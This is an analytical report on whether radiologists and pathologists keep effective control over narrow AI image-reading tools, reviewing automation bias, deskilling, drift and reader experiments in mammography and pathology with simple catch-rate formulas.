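# Do people keep control of narrow AI tools? Evidence on deference and skill loss from radiology and pathology

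## The assumption that a narrow tool leaves the human in charge

A narrow AI tool is software that does one bounded task and leaves the decision to a person. Clinicians use many such tools to read medical images. These tools mark suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), flag a CT scan that may show bleeding in the brain, point to a patch of tissue on a biopsy slide, or draw a box around a possible polyp in live colonoscopy video. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared at least 255 AI devices for radiology in 2025, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. With a narrow tool, a clinician, whom researchers call the reader, still interprets the image and signs the report.

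Much medical regulation and several proposals for safe AI assume that radiologists and pathologists stay in charge of a narrow tool because it only makes suggestions, which they can ignore if they disagree. This assumption needs to be tested against evidence, because they may stop checking a tool that is usually right and, after years of using it, may lose the ability to check it.

### Who relies on it

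One of the fullest statements of this assumption in AI safety comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for building AI tools instead of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (roughly, systems that match or far exceed people at all kinds of tasks). Its chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, the capable but narrow program that beat the best human Go players. He argues that systems with two of the properties need major efforts to manage, and that nobody should build a system with all three for now. Under this scheme, mammography software belongs in the same lowest-risk group as AlphaGo.

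Aguirre proposes two ways to make such a system controllable. First, people should be "deeply and centrally involved in what the system is doing" and should not hand it key decisions, and he thinks most current AI already fits that description. Second, a system that acts by itself should come with a guarantee, by which he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He does not require a number for human oversight, though one could reasonably ask how often the person involved stops a mistake.

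Aguirre thinks tools carry risks that are "probably, in principle" manageable. His chapter lists dangers such as misuse, impersonation, lost jobs and manipulation. The listed danger closest to this report's subject is "inappropriate automation", which means giving machines work that they do badly or that ethics and law reserve for people. The list does not include the case of a conscientious professional who has a good tool and gradually stops checking it.

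The coalition behind the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive advocates (Hardin, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, 2026). The declaration calls for "controllable AI tools" and for people to have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". A separate principle is that AI should not enfeeble its users. A hospital can give radiologists and pathologists the authority to override a tool by writing it into a policy, but their capacity to do so can decline without anyone intending it.

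Medical regulators made the same assumption. In *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the FDA moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and some other images from class III, its strictest category, to class II. The rule for this software in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes a device that directs clinicians' attention and is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". A similar rule for pathology, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires the label to tell users to carry out a complete standard evaluation of the slide as well.

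The reasoning is most explicit in the FDA's news release on Paige Prostate, a tool that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. The release names false negatives and false positives as the risks, and says they are mitigated because the tool only assists and a qualified pathologist evaluates the case alongside other clinical information. The FDA is therefore relying on the pathologist to catch the tool's errors. NICE, England's health-technology assessor, took a similar view of the tool's role. Its *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2021) describes the tool as an addition to standard care.

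The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) warns that this mechanism can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, when one's own judgement would have been right. The guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. It adds that urgency makes the bias worse because people have no time to weigh other information.

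In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from premarket review, under certain conditions. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. Harrison.ai had argued, among other things, that radiologists readily notice changes in a tool that affect safety. The agency disagreed, as Carey reports. The patient's true condition may not be known until after the tool's output has led to a misdiagnosis, and a physician looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This doesn't contradict the news release on Paige Prostate, since clinicians can reduce harm on average and still be poor at noticing when a tool has gone wrong. But it leaves open how much protection they provide.

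### Four conditions of control

"In control" is too vague to test as it stands. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can lose control by degrees, and to systems far below superintelligence. If so, it makes sense to look for parts that can fail separately. For a reader with a tool there are four:

1. The reader looks at the case.
2. The reader could spot the tool's error unaided, meaning with the tool switched off.
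3. The reader overrides the tool when an error appears. An override is any human decision that goes against the tool's output.
4. The override changes what happens to the patient.

These conditions form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. For a given tool error:

P(harm averted) = P(looks) × P(could spot it, given a look) × P(overrides, given both) × P(outcome changes, given an override)

If each of the four conditions holds nine times in ten, the reader averts the harm from about 66 of every 100 tool errors. Multiplying the first three probabilities gives the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that the reader corrects, which here is about 73 in 100. The conditions need not be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

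The second condition is the easiest to take for granted. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. The fourth condition can fail for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as when colleagues outvote a reader who was right or when the treatment would have been the same regardless. A high rate of overrides is weak evidence of control by itself, because readers who override a tool at random will correct some of its errors and reject many of its correct answers.

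### How clinicians read a mammogram and a slide

European breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms, typically every two years between the ages of 50 and 69. A radiographer takes two views of each breast. Most programmes then use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram, in many places without seeing each other's verdict. If both call it normal, the woman gets a letter and an invitation to the next round. Disputed cases go to arbitration by a third reader or a conference of readers, and some programmes also send cases that both readers flagged.

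The conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, which usually start with extra X-ray views and ultrasound. If suspicion remains, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. Most recalled women do not have cancer. Some women with a normal result do have it, and if a doctor diagnoses it before the next screening round, the programme records an interval cancer. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each screen, so there is no second reader for software to replace.

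Technicians fix the tissue sample, embed it in wax, slice it thinly and stain it. In a digital laboratory, they also scan the glass slide. A pathologist then surveys the whole slide at low magnification, zooms in on anything odd and, if doubt remains, orders more sections or special stains or asks a colleague. Often only one pathologist reads a routine slide. That pathologist's diagnosis carries more weight than a screening reader's because treatment may follow directly from it.

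Tools enter this work at four points, and each puts strain on a different part of the chain.

A tool can triage scans before a clinician reads them. Under the eCFR rule, triage software alerts clinicians to an urgent scan but does not mark the image or remove cases from the queue, so the first condition still holds. Screening programmes can give triage a larger role by using the tool's score to determine how many people read a mammogram.

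Some tools can mark the image while the doctor is reading it. Computer-aided detection (CAD), the mammography software used before deep learning, did this. CADe, a similar tool for colonoscopy, uses deep learning to outline possible polyps while the doctor moves the camera. The doctor still examines the image, but the marks influence where they look, and an unmarked area may get less attention than it would have without the tool.

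A tool can raise an alert after the doctor has read the image. *Paige Prostate*, an entry in AccessGUDID, the US register of medical devices, describes this arrangement. The pathologist completes an initial review, and if the software detects suspicious tissue, it gives the coordinates of the single most suspicious spot. Forming an opinion first ought to protect against deference to the tool, provided the initial review stays as careful as it was before the tool was introduced.

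Finally, software can replace one of the two readers. The remaining reader and the conference are then the only human checks.

### Measuring errors

The table shows one round of screening for 1,000 women. The figures are invented, but they are of the size that European programmes see.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 962 | 964 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

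Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that readers call positive, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call negative, here 962 of 992, or 97%. The recall rate is 3.6%, and one in six recalled women has cancer. Overall accuracy is useless here because a reader who called every mammogram normal would be right 99.2% of the time.

A tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on its operating threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Colonoscopy requires a different measure because the growths a doctor missed can't be counted without repeating the examination. Performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth.

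Now suppose that a tool, like the readers in the table, finds six of the eight cancers. If the reader and the tool miss the same two, even an attentive reader catches neither of the tool's misses. If they miss different ones, a reader who isn't swayed by the lack of a flag catches both. The reader could therefore catch anywhere from zero to 100% of the tool's misses with the same two sensitivities, so knowing that both are good at finding cancers is not enough to tell whether the reader can supervise the tool.

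For software that marks images, the eCFR rule requires evidence that readers perform better on average with the device, but not evidence of how often they catch its mistakes. A tool that makes few mistakes can raise average performance even if readers accept nearly all of those mistakes.

The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary practice because the errors are rare. With two missed cancers per 1,000 women, a reader encounters one such error in every 500 mammograms, and nothing alerts the reader to it. Experimenters therefore use enriched test sets, which contain far more disease or tool errors than ordinary practice, but readers who expect disease may search differently.

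### Deference, deskilling and drift

Discussions of over-reliance often run together three problems that have different causes and need different studies.

Deference means accepting a tool's output without a check that would have caught its errors. It happens while a reader is using the tool and can stop when the tool is turned off. Its causes include automation bias and a full worklist. To detect it, researchers can give the same readers comparable cases with correct tool output, incorrect output, or none. A reader who misses a cancer that the tool failed to flag has not shown automation bias if they would have missed it without the tool.

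Deskilling is a fall in a trained person's unaided performance after using a tool. It develops over months or years and persists when the tool is off, so measuring it requires taking the tool away. Wu in effect distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where trainees who have had AI from the start never develop the ability. A before-and-after comparison can't detect never-skilling, because these trainees have no pre-AI performance to compare against.

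Hospital leaders disagree about how much lost skill matters. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. His example is a fair warning against nostalgia for old skills, but it fits image reading badly. Surgeons needed open surgery only as an occasional fallback, whereas readers use their unaided skill to check the tool on every case. If they lose that skill, the second condition of control is no longer met.

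Drift is a change in the tool's performance after deployment because patients, equipment or software have changed. The reader may be as skilled and careful as before.

Suppose a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year finds 60 cancers in the year before it installs a tool and 50 in the year after. The drop could be due to deference, deskilling, a new X-ray machine whose images the tool handles poorly, or luck, since a yearly count of about 60 will vary by seven or eight either way by chance. The clinic would need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because lost skill would call for retraining the readers, while trouble with the new machine's images might require recalibrating the tool.

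Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can distinguish between these explanations. A biopsy, a cancer registry or the next screening round usually shows, eventually, whether a reading was correct. Researchers can also switch a tool off and measure how its users perform without it. However, the wait for a definite answer varies. Women whom readers recall get one within weeks, while a missed cancer may not be found for years, and a very slow-growing one may never be found.

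The clinicians studied are also well placed to stay in control. They have years of training, and a mistake could harm a patient or lead them to lose their licence, so they have more reason to check an AI's output than most users do. But the work is repetitive, and at the rate in the table, 124 of every 125 screening mammograms show no cancer.

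## Theory: why a reliable tool invites less checking

Engineers met this problem in chemical plants and cockpits decades before medical AI. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge observed that engineers who automate a plant because its operators are unreliable still rely on those operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both tasks get harder as the automation becomes more reliable.

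### Bainbridge's ironies

Taking over gets harder because skill fades without use. Someone who has watched a plant run itself for years may handle the controls like a beginner, and people usually take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people build it only by acting and seeing the result. Former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported a worry that later generations would never acquire those operators' skills, which is close to what Wu calls never-skilling.

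A reliable tool is harder to watch because so little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An engineer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a radiologist who must sign every report may sign without checking it properly.

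Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. Engineers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Not all of this theory applies to medical images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a warning light can come and go unseen, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Readers who use CAD or CADe also still examine every image, so they keep practicing their skill. And the supposedly impossible task of checking the tool may be possible if the reader and the tool make mistakes on different cases.

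### Attention and two kinds of error

A reader with a narrow tool does the task and supervises a machine at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias in people who use decision aids, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine, and it appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention is central to both problems, that both affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

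On this account, even a diligent, skeptical reader can defer to the tool, because attention is limited and it makes sense to move it away from whatever the tool handles well. The reader still opens the image but searches it less thoroughly. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) describes this pattern in an eye-tracking experiment, where radiologists with AI looked at less of the breast.

The FDA distinguishes between errors of commission and omission, and readers are much better protected against the first. A wrong mark leads the reader to the mistake, but nothing on the screen shows where to look for a cancer that the tool did not mark.

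A tool can also miss one tumour while correctly marking others. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 British screening readers on 600 difficult test cases. One woman had three tumours in the same breast. The AI flagged two and missed the third, as did 446 of the 713 readers who judged the case without AI. A surgeon who knew of only two tumours might have chosen a smaller operation than the woman needed.

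### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, with or without a tool. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The proposed explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before calling something a target.

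Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital practice's normal workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of its cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

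The comparison is imperfect because the clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the rarity of cancer. But radiologists had, if anything, more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real. Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly had disappointing results, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

### What a second check is worth

Let s be the tool's sensitivity, so that it misses a share (1 − s) of cancers, and let m be the share of those missed cancers that the reader misses too. If the reader accepts every correct mark, the share of all cancers that the pair misses is:

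(1 − s) × m

Suppose the tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and the reader also misses a share m of those 10, for a catch rate of 1 − m. If m is 20%, the reader and tool together miss two cancers. If m is 80%, they miss eight, so the reader adds little.

The idea comes from reliability engineering. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied it to CAD in breast screening. Their version allows for readers who dismiss correct marks. If d is the share of correctly marked cancers that the reader still fails to recall, then:

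P(cancer missed) = (1 − s) × m + s × d

The gap between m and d determines how much a better tool would help. In a worked example with invented but realistic figures, Strigini and colleagues cut the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth. The share of cancers that the reader and tool together missed fell only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers did nearly as well on easy cancers without a correct mark as with one. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which made up only a tenth of the total, lowered the share to 17.1%.

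The reader's overall miss rate can be used for m only if the reader's errors are independent of the tool's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 8% of hazards (20% × 40%).

In practice they rarely are, because some cancers are hard for everyone. Strigini and colleagues add a term for this:

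P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the tool tend to be hard for the reader too. This can happen even if the reader never sees the tool's output. Seeing that output adds a second source of dependence, so *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) treats independence between the two judgements on a given case as an idealisation.

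In a test by Taib and colleagues, the software failed to locate 13 of 328 tumours. The average reader missed about 17% of all tumours, but the median miss rate for those 13 was 62.6%. If readers' misses were unrelated to the software's, a reader would be expected to miss about two of the 13, whereas the higher rate gives about eight. None of these readers had seen the AI's output, so deference did not cause these misses. Thirteen tumours is a small sample, though, and the organisers had picked hard cases.

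Results look better on other tasks. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, the radiologist and the AI both missed only two of 197 hip fractures. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI services missed 45 brain bleeds, while radiologists with access to the AI results missed 12. The radiologists therefore caught at least 33 (73%) of the 45 bleeds that the AI missed.

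Assistance can also change m. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge material such as AI agents' plans and factual claims. On questions that the AI model got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people with one kind of AI help, although overall accuracy hardly differed. The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain the whole gap.

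Readers can also become overconfident when they and the AI tend to miss the same things. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models "correlation neglect", in which a person treats agreement with the AI as independent confirmation. A reader who sees nothing suspicious may feel more certain when the AI marks nothing either, even if the same dense tissue hid a lesion from both.

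### What experience can teach

Readers have few chances to learn from experience when to distrust a reliable tool. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the tool misses 10% of those cancers, it misses 0.6 per 1,000 women, so a reader encounters a miss about once in 1,667 examinations.

Taib and colleagues note that British screening readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At that rate, a reader's mammograms include three cancers a year that the tool misses and 27 that it correctly marks. If m is 60%, the reader notices about one of the three misses and learns of the others only if they surface later and someone traces them back. If the tool deteriorated and began to miss 20% of cancers, the reader would notice perhaps two misses a year instead of one, a change nobody could distinguish from chance.

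If the tool marks 5% of healthy women, the reader sees about 250 false alarms a year. Readers therefore learn a good deal from experience about the tool's false alarms but almost nothing about the cancers it fails to mark.

The tool also divides mammograms into two groups with very different rates of cancer. With these figures, about one in ten marked mammograms shows cancer, compared with roughly one in 1,600 unmarked ones. Before the tool, the rate was one in 167 for all mammograms. If readers adjust their effort to how often they find cancer, they will search the unmarked images least, and those contain all the cancers that only a person could catch. This prediction is an inference from Wolfe's work, and readers may not adjust to the two groups separately. Using software to remove normal cases from the worklist would not help much. Wolfe, whom Hall quotes, calculates that removing half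 of them would raise the prevalence of cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

### When deference makes sense

Evans and colleagues call the response to rare targets "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, and the same defense can apply to deference. Radiologists in the experiment Hall describes took about 30 seconds per mammogram. If the tool misses one cancer in every 1,667 mammograms, finding that cancer means reading for 14 hours. A reader who catches 40% of the tool's misses would therefore spend about 35 hours on each extra cancer, whereas a reader without a tool, who finds 83% of all cancers, spends less than two hours on each. A radiologist with urgent scans waiting might do more good by reading those than by checking the tool.

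Overriding a good tool is also risky, because it helps only if the reader is more likely than the tool to be right when they disagree. In Shi and colleagues' data, people working alone were right and the AI model wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the model was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Always siding with the people would therefore have been less accurate than always siding with the model.

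The two-part formula shows how distrust of the tool can lead to more missed cancers. Suppose the tool finds 900 of 1,000 cancers, readers miss 60% of the cancers it misses (m = 60%), and they dismiss 5% of its correct marks. Together they miss 60 + 45 = 105 cancers. Now suppose a campaign against over-reliance lowers m to 40% but doubles the share of correct marks that readers dismiss to 10%. Readers then catch more of the cancers the tool misses, but the total missed rises to 40 + 90 = 130.

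Experienced doctors sometimes rely on a tool too little to benefit from it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, about CADe. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it, complaining of false alarms and alerts for polyps they considered unimportant. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Thirteen interviews cannot show whose patients did better, but they suggest that false alarms, the kind of error users see most, can make them lose trust in a tool.

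Deferring to a tool makes sense for average outcomes if the tool is as good as the reader believes, but readers can hardly learn whether it is from their own cases. A reader who defers for sound reasons still fails to catch the tool's errors, so deference is unacceptable to someone who relies on the reader as a safeguard, even if it gives the best results on average.

### Predictions

| Kind of study | What theory predicts | What complicates the test |
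|---|---|---|
| Reader experiments in radiology and pathology | Readers do worse with wrong output than with none, especially under time pressure | Cancer is common in enriched test sets, so readers may search harder than usual |
| Records of routine use | Gains on marked cancers come with some losses on unmarked ones, so average detection may rise little | Patients, equipment and staff change over the same period |
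| Studies that take the tool away | Unaided performance falls, most where the tool has replaced most of the practice | Readers who still examine every image keep practising |
| Prospective screening trials | Detection can improve even if readers catch few of the tool's errors | A good result does not show that readers were checking |
| Monitoring after deployment | Readers notice extra false alarms long before extra missed cancers | Missed cancers take years to surface |

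These predictions give the direction of each effect but not its size. Bainbridge's argument would hold whether skill fell by 1% or by half, and the formula is useful only once someone has measured m and d for a particular tool and its readers. The estimates of m above range from at most 27% for brain bleeds to about 63% for the tumours the mammography software failed to locate. Since the mammogram readers worked without AI, their figure does not measure how much deference would add.

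## Reader experiments in radiology: what happens when the tool is wrong

A tool's misses are rare in ordinary practice, so researchers studying how readers handle them build experiments around real or invented ones. Radiologists read old images with known diagnoses, and the researchers control what the tool shows. If the same radiologists read the same cases with and without the tool, the difference in how many cancers they miss shows how much deference adds to m, the share of the tool's missed cancers that the reader also misses.

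### Wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade breast findings and decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a purported AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as a training set, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

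| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but it did not fully protect them. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, still gave an incorrect rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high.

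The drops probably overstate deference, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate anyway. Even when shown the correct category, radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time, so their unaided accuracy may have been well below 80%. A wrong category also matters less than a missed cancer. A radiologist who picks category 4 (suspicious) when the right answer is 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) has made an error on this measure, but the woman would normally have a biopsy either way.

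AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, and then with AI ratings and heatmaps meant to explain them, with at least a month between readings. The investigators secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. Readers followed the altered ratings in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

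The least experienced Milan readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the altered cases, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the heatmaps cut this to 20.0%. But each of the three experience levels had only two radiologists, and the heatmaps came last, when the readers were seeing the mammograms for the third time. Explanations barely helped in another experiment, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that chance could explain.

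The measured rate of deference depends heavily on how researchers count it. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement, and reported a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts.

### Cancers without a mark

In the Dratsch and Milan experiments, the system always gave a rating that a radiologist could question. A group at the University of Nottingham tested the harder case, in which the tool fails to mark a cancer.

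In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later the readers judged the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial AI tool, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many genuine Lunit errors. The tool had missed cancer in 14 of the 40 mammograms that showed it and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

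On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, so m rose from 29% to 61%. The same readers had already found most of these cancers without the tool, so the second of the four conditions of control (being able to spot the error unaided) largely held. The problem was that readers with the tool either didn't look carefully enough or looked and didn't override it.

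The false alarms had the opposite effect. Median specificity on those 14 healthy cases rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three women without the tool and five or six with it. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why wrong marks might make readers more accurate. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall one healthy woman when they read alone. The tool put three marks on her mammogram, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers wanted to recall her after seeing them. A score of 35 counts as a false alarm when the threshold is 10, but it may well reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot.

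Both results could also have arisen because readers became less willing to recall women by the second round. Every reader worked without the tool first and with it second, so such a shift would have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women when they used the tool. It would also have made them miss more of the 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly, so their sensitivity on those 26 could distinguish the two explanations.

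Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in one group of cases. Taib and colleagues' abstract says these were the false-alarm cases, while AuntMinnie says they were the missed cancers. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

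The changes in gaze look too small to support that explanation by themselves. Fixations per second fell by about 6%, while the number of these cancers that a typical reader found fell by almost half. Readers may have dropped the few fixations that would have landed on the cancer, or they may have looked straight at it, hesitated, and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. An average over the whole image can't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference matters because making readers search for longer would help in the first case but do little in the second.

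### A narrower search that found more

A Dutch-led group also tracked readers' eyes and reached a much more favourable conclusion. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without a commercial tool, which Hall (2025) identifies as Transpara. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer.

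The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the tool. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time barely changed.

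The radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with the tool, compared with 11.1% without it. They spent longer on areas containing a lesion, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which was true for these cases.

But the same behaviour would produce the Nottingham result on a different set of cases. A reader who moves attention from unmarked to marked areas is better at finding cancers the tool has marked and worse at finding the ones it hasn't. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move more quickly through clearly normal cases. She also warns that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk fairly low because the software performs about as well as radiologists. Whether that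 performance is good enough depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much the reader gains when it is right.

### The break-even point

Suppose the tool finds 90% of cancers. This is a reasonable round figure: in an earlier Nottingham comparison, which Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* reports, software and the average of 552 human readers both reached 90% to 91% on difficult test cases. If seeing the tool's output costs readers 32 points of sensitivity on the 10% of cancers it misses, their overall sensitivity falls by:

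0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points

To make up for this, readers must do better on the 90% of cancers that the tool marks. The gain they need on those is:

3.2 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 3.6 points

By the earlier figures, a British reader's tool marks 27 cancers a year and misses three. If this reader deferred to the tool as much as the Nottingham readers did, the reader would miss about one of those three that they would have found without it. To make up for that, the reader would have to find one more of the 27 marked cancers than they would without the tool.

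That doesn't seem hard to achieve. Gommers's radiologists gained 5.5 points overall, which includes any losses on cancers that the tool missed. If their tool also missed 10% of cancers and they lost 32 points on those, they must have gained nearly ten points on the rest. So the two eye-tracking experiments are compatible, because readers can do badly at catching the tool's errors and still find more cancers with it than without it.

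The sum depends on the tool's operating threshold. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports an evaluation in which researchers used a state cancer registry to identify cancers. The tool found 74.4% of cancers when only women it rated as elevated risk counted as positive, and 94.0% when those at intermediate risk counted too. The table applies the 32-point loss to both thresholds.

| Tool's sensitivity | Overall loss from the tool's misses | Gain needed on the cancers it marks |
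|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | 8.2 points | 11.0 points |
| 90% (assumed) | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 94.0% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |

A lower threshold makes it easier to break even, and the Nottingham researchers recommend that vendors set thresholds to minimize misses, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, but a vendor would probably need a better tool to do both. In the registry evaluation, going from 74.4% to 94.0% raised the share of women flagged from 14.0% to 41.8%. Marks also take time to read. AuntMinnie gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for Nottingham cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

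The 32-point loss is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from 14 cancers that researchers selected, and readers working alone found most of them. In the larger Nottingham test, readers without AI found only about 37% of the 13 tumours that the software failed to locate, so their detection rate had less room to fall. If deference again made readers miss a bit under half of the tumours they would otherwise have found, the loss would be about 17 points instead of 32, and the break-even gain would fall to about 1.9 points.

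The sum also counts all cancers equally and leaves out false alarms. A tool that helps readers find slow-growing cancers but leads them to miss aggressive ones could show no net loss on this measure and still do harm.

### Radiologists who give the tool too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, so accuracy means agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

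The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's by about 18%. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the clinical history did.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and harmed those who would have been confident that a finding was absent. More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own.

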